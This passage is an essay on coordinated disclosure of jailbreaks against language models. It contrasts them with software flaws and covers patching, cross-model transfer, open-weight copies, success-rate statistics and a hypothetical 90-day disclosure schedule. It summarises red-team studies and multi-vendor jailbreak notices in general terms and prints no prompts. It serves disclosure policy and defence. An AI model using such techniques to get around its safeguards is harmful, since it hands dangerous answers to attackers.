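On 17 November, Space Rogue, a veteran of L0pht, the group that had championed full disclosure in the 1990s, complained about another early publication. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026), he wrote that his employer, Semgrep, had prepared protections for its customers under an embargo, but that others had published a blog post about six hours early, before the vendor's patch was out. He blamed security firms' desire for clicks and headlines. He did not name the publisher or give its reasons, and Semgrep competes for the same clicks and headlines.

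Space Rogue still supports publishing a flaw when a vendor refuses to fix it. He also thinks evidence of active attacks can justify ending an embargo early. But he thinks a firm that dislikes the terms should refuse them or set its own deadline, rather than accept early access and then break the agreement. Chainguard's case is harder to judge by this standard. It found the flaw on a Friday and received the full details the next day, so it could have declined them and negotiated its own date as an independent finder. Instead it joined the group and helped test the fixes.

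## How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

The disputes over the PHP and Linux embargoes were mostly about timing. Everyone expected a patch that would fix the flaw for anyone who installed it. That expectation doesn't hold for jailbreaks, and neither do several others on which software researchers based their rules for publication.

### Blocking one method and closing the class

The developer of a hosted model runs every copy itself, so blocking a jailbreak protects all its users at once, which software vendors can rarely do. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Linux kernel flaws on Android phones, found a median wait of 181 days between the fix in the main kernel code and the phone update, across eight combinations of flaw and Pixel phone.

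By contrast, 18 days after the government's order, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked most uses of Amazon's technique. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches every 24 hours, so an attacker would get only a few answers from each new jailbreak. Users of a hosted model also don't need the 30 days that Project Zero gave people to install a patch. These differences favour embargoes of days or weeks.

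The fix is also narrower than a software patch. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models for FAR.AI that July. They assumed developers had already blocked the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, so they wrote new prompts based on mostly public techniques. These prompts produced the universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite. A developer therefore has to test a fix on variations of the jailbreak too. In the example safety case, the developer edits a jailbreak in many ways and gives the versions to different testers.

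*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives some idea of how long jailbreaks keep working. Hall's organisation, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty for AI systems and tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Of these, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown in June cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum.

The trend is encouraging, but Hall did not give the size of the catalogue or define success. He also didn't say how many of the jailbreaks Anthropic had known about and tried to block, so the numbers are better evidence of how long techniques last than of how long fixes last. 0DIN sells a scanner for such testing.

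Some classes of software flaws also persist. Resilient Cyber compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The industry has never eliminated SQL injection, but programmers can permanently fix a particular flaw by separating commands from data. A language model receives both as ordinary language, which makes them much harder to separate. Anthropic accepts that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

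Publishing a software flaw after a patch is released mainly endangers people who haven't installed the patch. When a developer fixes a jailbreak in a hosted model, every user gets the fix, but the published details can still help someone find a variation that works.

### What Vassilev proved

A mathematical argument published in May 2026 seems to show that developers can never eliminate jailbreaks entirely. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof to the guardrails of AI systems. NIST, where Vassilev works, presented the result as showing that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails.

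Vassilev represents a guardrail as a checker, C. Given a statement T and a proposed proof p, the checker returns 1 only if T is true and it can verify p. His theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement T for which

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose prompts can be of any length. Then a policy forbids infinitely many of them, because adding harmless words to the longest forbidden prompt would make a longer one that is still forbidden.
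2. Take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some *x*, and then prints *x*. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so for a large enough *n* it is shorter than *n* bits.
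4. If the program ever printed *x*, a short program would have produced a prompt that supposedly has none. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, although the statement is true of many prompts.

Vassilev then makes a similar argument for real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but there are still far too many for anyone to test them all.

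The theorem is weaker than NIST's summary. The statement that the checker can't prove is about how short a program could generate a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The program in the third step needs a way to list the forbidden prompts, so the argument depends on something being able to recognise them. A guardrail also doesn't have to prove anything about a prompt to block it. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every jailbreak, though it would be useless. If prompts have limited length, a long enough list could in principle sort every one correctly, so the obstacle there is the resources needed.

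In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They require the filter to let innocent prompts through nearly always, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. In their construction, the harmful request sits inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. They admit that the models in the proof behave in a contrived way. Their result is a good reason not to rely only on filters outside the model, but it doesn't show that any existing model has this weakness.

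A developer can't learn from either proof how many jailbreaks its model has, how hard they are to find or how dangerous the answers would be. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a jailbreak, and that adding rules still makes their work harder. He recommends constant searching and updating until finding a new jailbreak costs more than attackers can afford. That seems achievable to some degree, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though they estimated the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

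Developers probably can't block this whole class of attacks, though the UK AI Security Institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6 is better evidence for this than the theorem is. A developer therefore can't reasonably ask a researcher to stay silent until the problem is solved.

### One finding, many developers

Kaminsky could work out whom to tell about the DNS flaw by finding out who made DNS software. A jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no code, and the person who finds it may have to try it on each model to learn which ones are affected.

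In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which described one technique that worked on eight companies' services and another that worked on seven. Each technique used almost exactly the same wording on every service it affected. CERT/CC had notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek 50 days before publishing, but Meta only 38 days before and X only 17. It wrote that affected vendors had changed their services, but the notice includes a statement from only one of them, DeepSeek, which called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its system's architecture.

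Transfer is common but far from certain. *SoK* (2026) compared published attacks and found that the one that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average against other models. Timm and colleagues tried the same kinds of attack on all four of their models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them. Because some models are better defended than others, transfer may be less of a concern for the best defended ones.

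But an attacker needs only one vulnerable model. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, experts noticed that jailbreak methods other developers had long since blocked still worked on it, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*. Coordinated disclosure often starts with one vendor that owns the flaw and can say when it is fixed. If a jailbreak works on several models, one developer's permission to publish doesn't show that the others are ready.

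### Copies that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch, so the old copies remain as vulnerable as before.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts, first in plain form and then using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rise averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, though that is a small sample. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreaks or didn't understand the altered prompts.

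Keeping such a jailbreak secret may not protect much. People who run their own copy of a model can leave out any separate classifier and retrain the model not to refuse, so they hardly need a jailbreak. This is a strong argument for short embargoes on open-weight models, but it doesn't apply to companies that offer these models to the public through their own services. Their customers can't retrain the model, and the companies could add a filter if someone warned them. However, the model's developer may not know which companies to warn.

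Researchers have dealt with hard-to-fix products before, such as NXP's Mifare chip. But NXP's customers wanted secure cards, whereas someone who keeps an old model for misuse wants it to stay vulnerable. Attackers can also use old copies indefinitely to develop jailbreaks for hosted models, a danger *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes.

### When the slide is the exploit

Lynn could explain his attack on Cisco's routers without handing over the exploit, but a jailbreak may be just a paragraph of ordinary English. Anyone in the audience who can read it on a slide can photograph it and type it into a chatbot, and anyone who pauses a recorded demonstration can copy it too.

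Leaving out a jailbreak's exact wording helps, but Timm and colleagues' work suggests that skilled people can often rebuild an attack from a published description of its mechanism, so the amount of explanation matters too. CERT/CC's notice described the two techniques in general terms and included no prompts. Timm and colleagues published shortened transcripts with the jailbreaks removed and sent the full versions privately to the affected developers.

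On the other hand, text is easy to block, so a developer that receives the prompt a week before a talk can make sure that the version on the slide no longer works. Many of the strongest jailbreaks are also too long or complicated for a slide, because they depend on an automated search or a lengthy conversation. People could always copy short software exploits from a screen, too. These points make an accidental leak less serious, but variations of the prompt remain useful, and a developer can't block the prompt on models it doesn't run.

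Withholding a jailbreak's prompt text makes the work harder to check. The MLCommons researchers kept their exact prompts, templates and code private but will let approved auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence. This is a reasonable substitute for publication if the developers don't choose everyone who is approved.

### Proving success without the dangerous answer

Security researchers often prove that they control a computer by making it open the calculator. This is harmless, and the audience understands that an attacker could run a malicious program instead. But the most convincing proof of a jailbreak is the dangerous answer itself, which the audience could keep and use.

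In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions, a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, and compared the scores with those for the plain questions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. In a separate test, the researchers put 25 harmful biology requests to the better protected models and reported how often the exchange got past the classifier. They could therefore show that a jailbreak evaded the safeguard and that the model still worked well, without printing a dangerous answer.

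Their results weaken a common reason for dismissing jailbreaks, at least for strong models answering short questions. Earlier research had found that complicated jailbreaks make a model less competent, so developers could hope that the forbidden answers would be too poor to use. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a subset of the jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%.

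Blacking out most of an answer is simpler, but then the audience can't tell whether the hidden part is correct. Models sometimes invent convincing details. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that the "internal parameters" in the example it had received were made up, so nothing had leaked. A relevant expert therefore needs to see the whole answer and vouch for it. Software researchers have also had to redact material, such as personal data, but the audience could usually still judge whether the attack had worked.

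### Success is a rate

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can fail ten times and then work. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. The researchers counted an answer as a jailbreak only if four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The strongest family of attacks succeeded on 5.0% of the requests against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8.

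A speaker can make a weak technique look reliable by repeating it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

A technique that works once in 20 attempts has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 95% chance in 59, but the audience sees only a screenshot of the success. One harmful answer also doesn't show that the jailbreak caused it, because the models in the MLCommons benchmark gave unsafe answers to 11% of the prompts that contained no jailbreak. A fair demonstration should therefore include the same requests without the jailbreak. MLCommons also found that its automated judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, which would exaggerate an attack's success.

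Failed attempts are just as easy to misread. If all ten attempts fail after a fix, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a hundred attempts all fail, that limit drops to about 3%.

Software exploits don't always work either. *Aftershock* tested 17 exploits ten times each, and only seven worked every time. The flaw was still in the code when an exploit failed, though, so one success proved it existed. A single success also matters for a jailbreak if the answer is complete instructions for a weapon, because the attacker doesn't need to ask again. But it can't show how reliable the technique is, or whether one developer's safeguards are worse than another's. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal only if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one subject, which is much more informative than a list of striking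 examples.

### People who can't patch anything

The argument that publicizing a software flaw lets users protect themselves was true of the administrators who read Bugtraq. But publicizing a jailbreak doesn't help someone whom an attacker might poison with a chatbot's assistance, because that person may never have used the model and has no update to install.

Some people can still act on news of a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber advises companies that use AI models to rank jailbreaks by seriousness and to put hard limits on what their AI agents can do. A company that learns its agent is easy to hijack can cut off the agent's access to customer records. Older disclosures also involved people who couldn't protect themselves, such as passengers and car owners who depended on someone else to replace a chip. But a transit operator faced losses of its own, whereas the people at risk from a jailbroken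 model may have no connection with any company that uses it.

Publicity about jailbreaks therefore has to work mainly by holding developers to account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that secrecy keeps policymakers and the public from learning how serious misuse risks are and how fast companies respond. They also cite an index by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, whose latest edition gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

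Holding developers accountable requires less published detail than helping people protect themselves sometimes did. Before a patch arrived, an administrator might need to know exactly how an attack on software worked to block it. A regulator or a customer choosing between models needs to know how often the safeguards fail, when the developer heard about the problem and what it did in response, none of which requires a working prompt. It is less clear whether publicity speeds up fixes for jailbreaks, because the best evidence, from Arora and colleagues, is about software vendors in the early 2000s. Naming a weakly protected model also shows attackers which one to target, a drawback that Timm and colleagues accepted when they published their ranking.

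### An invented example on a 90-day schedule

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on three hosted models, A, B and C, and on an open-weight model, D. Out of 100 requests, it succeeds on 80 with A, 60 with B, 40 with C and 75 with D. Without the jailbreak, each model answers at most two of those requests. She reports it to all four developers on the same day and plans to present it at a conference 90 days later.

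| Day | Who knows | Who can act | What a talk could safely show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher and the four developers | A, B and C's developers can block the jailbreak; D's can start on a safer version | Nothing about this jailbreak |
| 3 | The same people | A's developer has blocked the exact prompt, but variations still work | Nothing |
| 14 | The same people | A's and B's developers have blocked the variations; C's hasn't replied | Nothing, because a hint could start a search while C is exposed |
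| 30 | Also the main companies that offer D as a service | They can add a filter or switch to D's new version | Nothing, and the larger group makes a leak more likely |
| 45 | Also an outside coordinator | The coordinator can contact senior staff at C's developer | Nothing, unless a leak makes a warning necessary |
| 60 | The same people | C's developer has blocked the jailbreak; the researcher can retest all three hosted models | That a universal jailbreak affected several models, without the method |
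| 90 | The public | Customers and regulators can question the developers; old copies of D remain vulnerable | Success rates before and after the fixes, the dates, a general account of the weakness and a harmless stand-in, but no prompt |

If only A and B had been vulnerable, the researcher could have given her talk after two or three weeks. Once the developers of A and B have blocked the jailbreak for everyone, waiting longer does little to protect people at risk from those models. She waits because of C, and to give companies that run D time to protect their services, though old copies of D will still be just as vulnerable on day 90.

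C's slow response gives other people more time to find the jailbreak. If they find jailbreaks as quickly as flaws in the faster of the two software scenarios (a 50% chance of rediscovery within 90 days), the chance that someone else has found this one is about 10% by day 14 and 37% by day 60. That person could be an attacker, or an enthusiast who posts it on social media that evening.

If C's developer never replies, the researcher faces a harder choice. A software researcher following Project Zero's rule would publish the technical details on day 90, partly to keep the deadline credible. But publishing the jailbreak prompt would give attackers a way to use C against people who can't defend themselves. The jailbreak researcher could instead name C, give the date of her report and show how often the jailbreak still worked the day before the talk. This would pressure C's developer and warn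 its customers. It would also point attackers towards C, but they would still have to find the method.

She should also be careful about publishing the prompt, even when all three hosted models pass her final test. Suppose A's developer releases a new model on day 120 and she finds that the old jailbreak works on 5 of her 100 requests. The developer can fix this quickly, but her slides from day 90 are already online. If they include the prompt, anyone could have tried it on the new model before she did.
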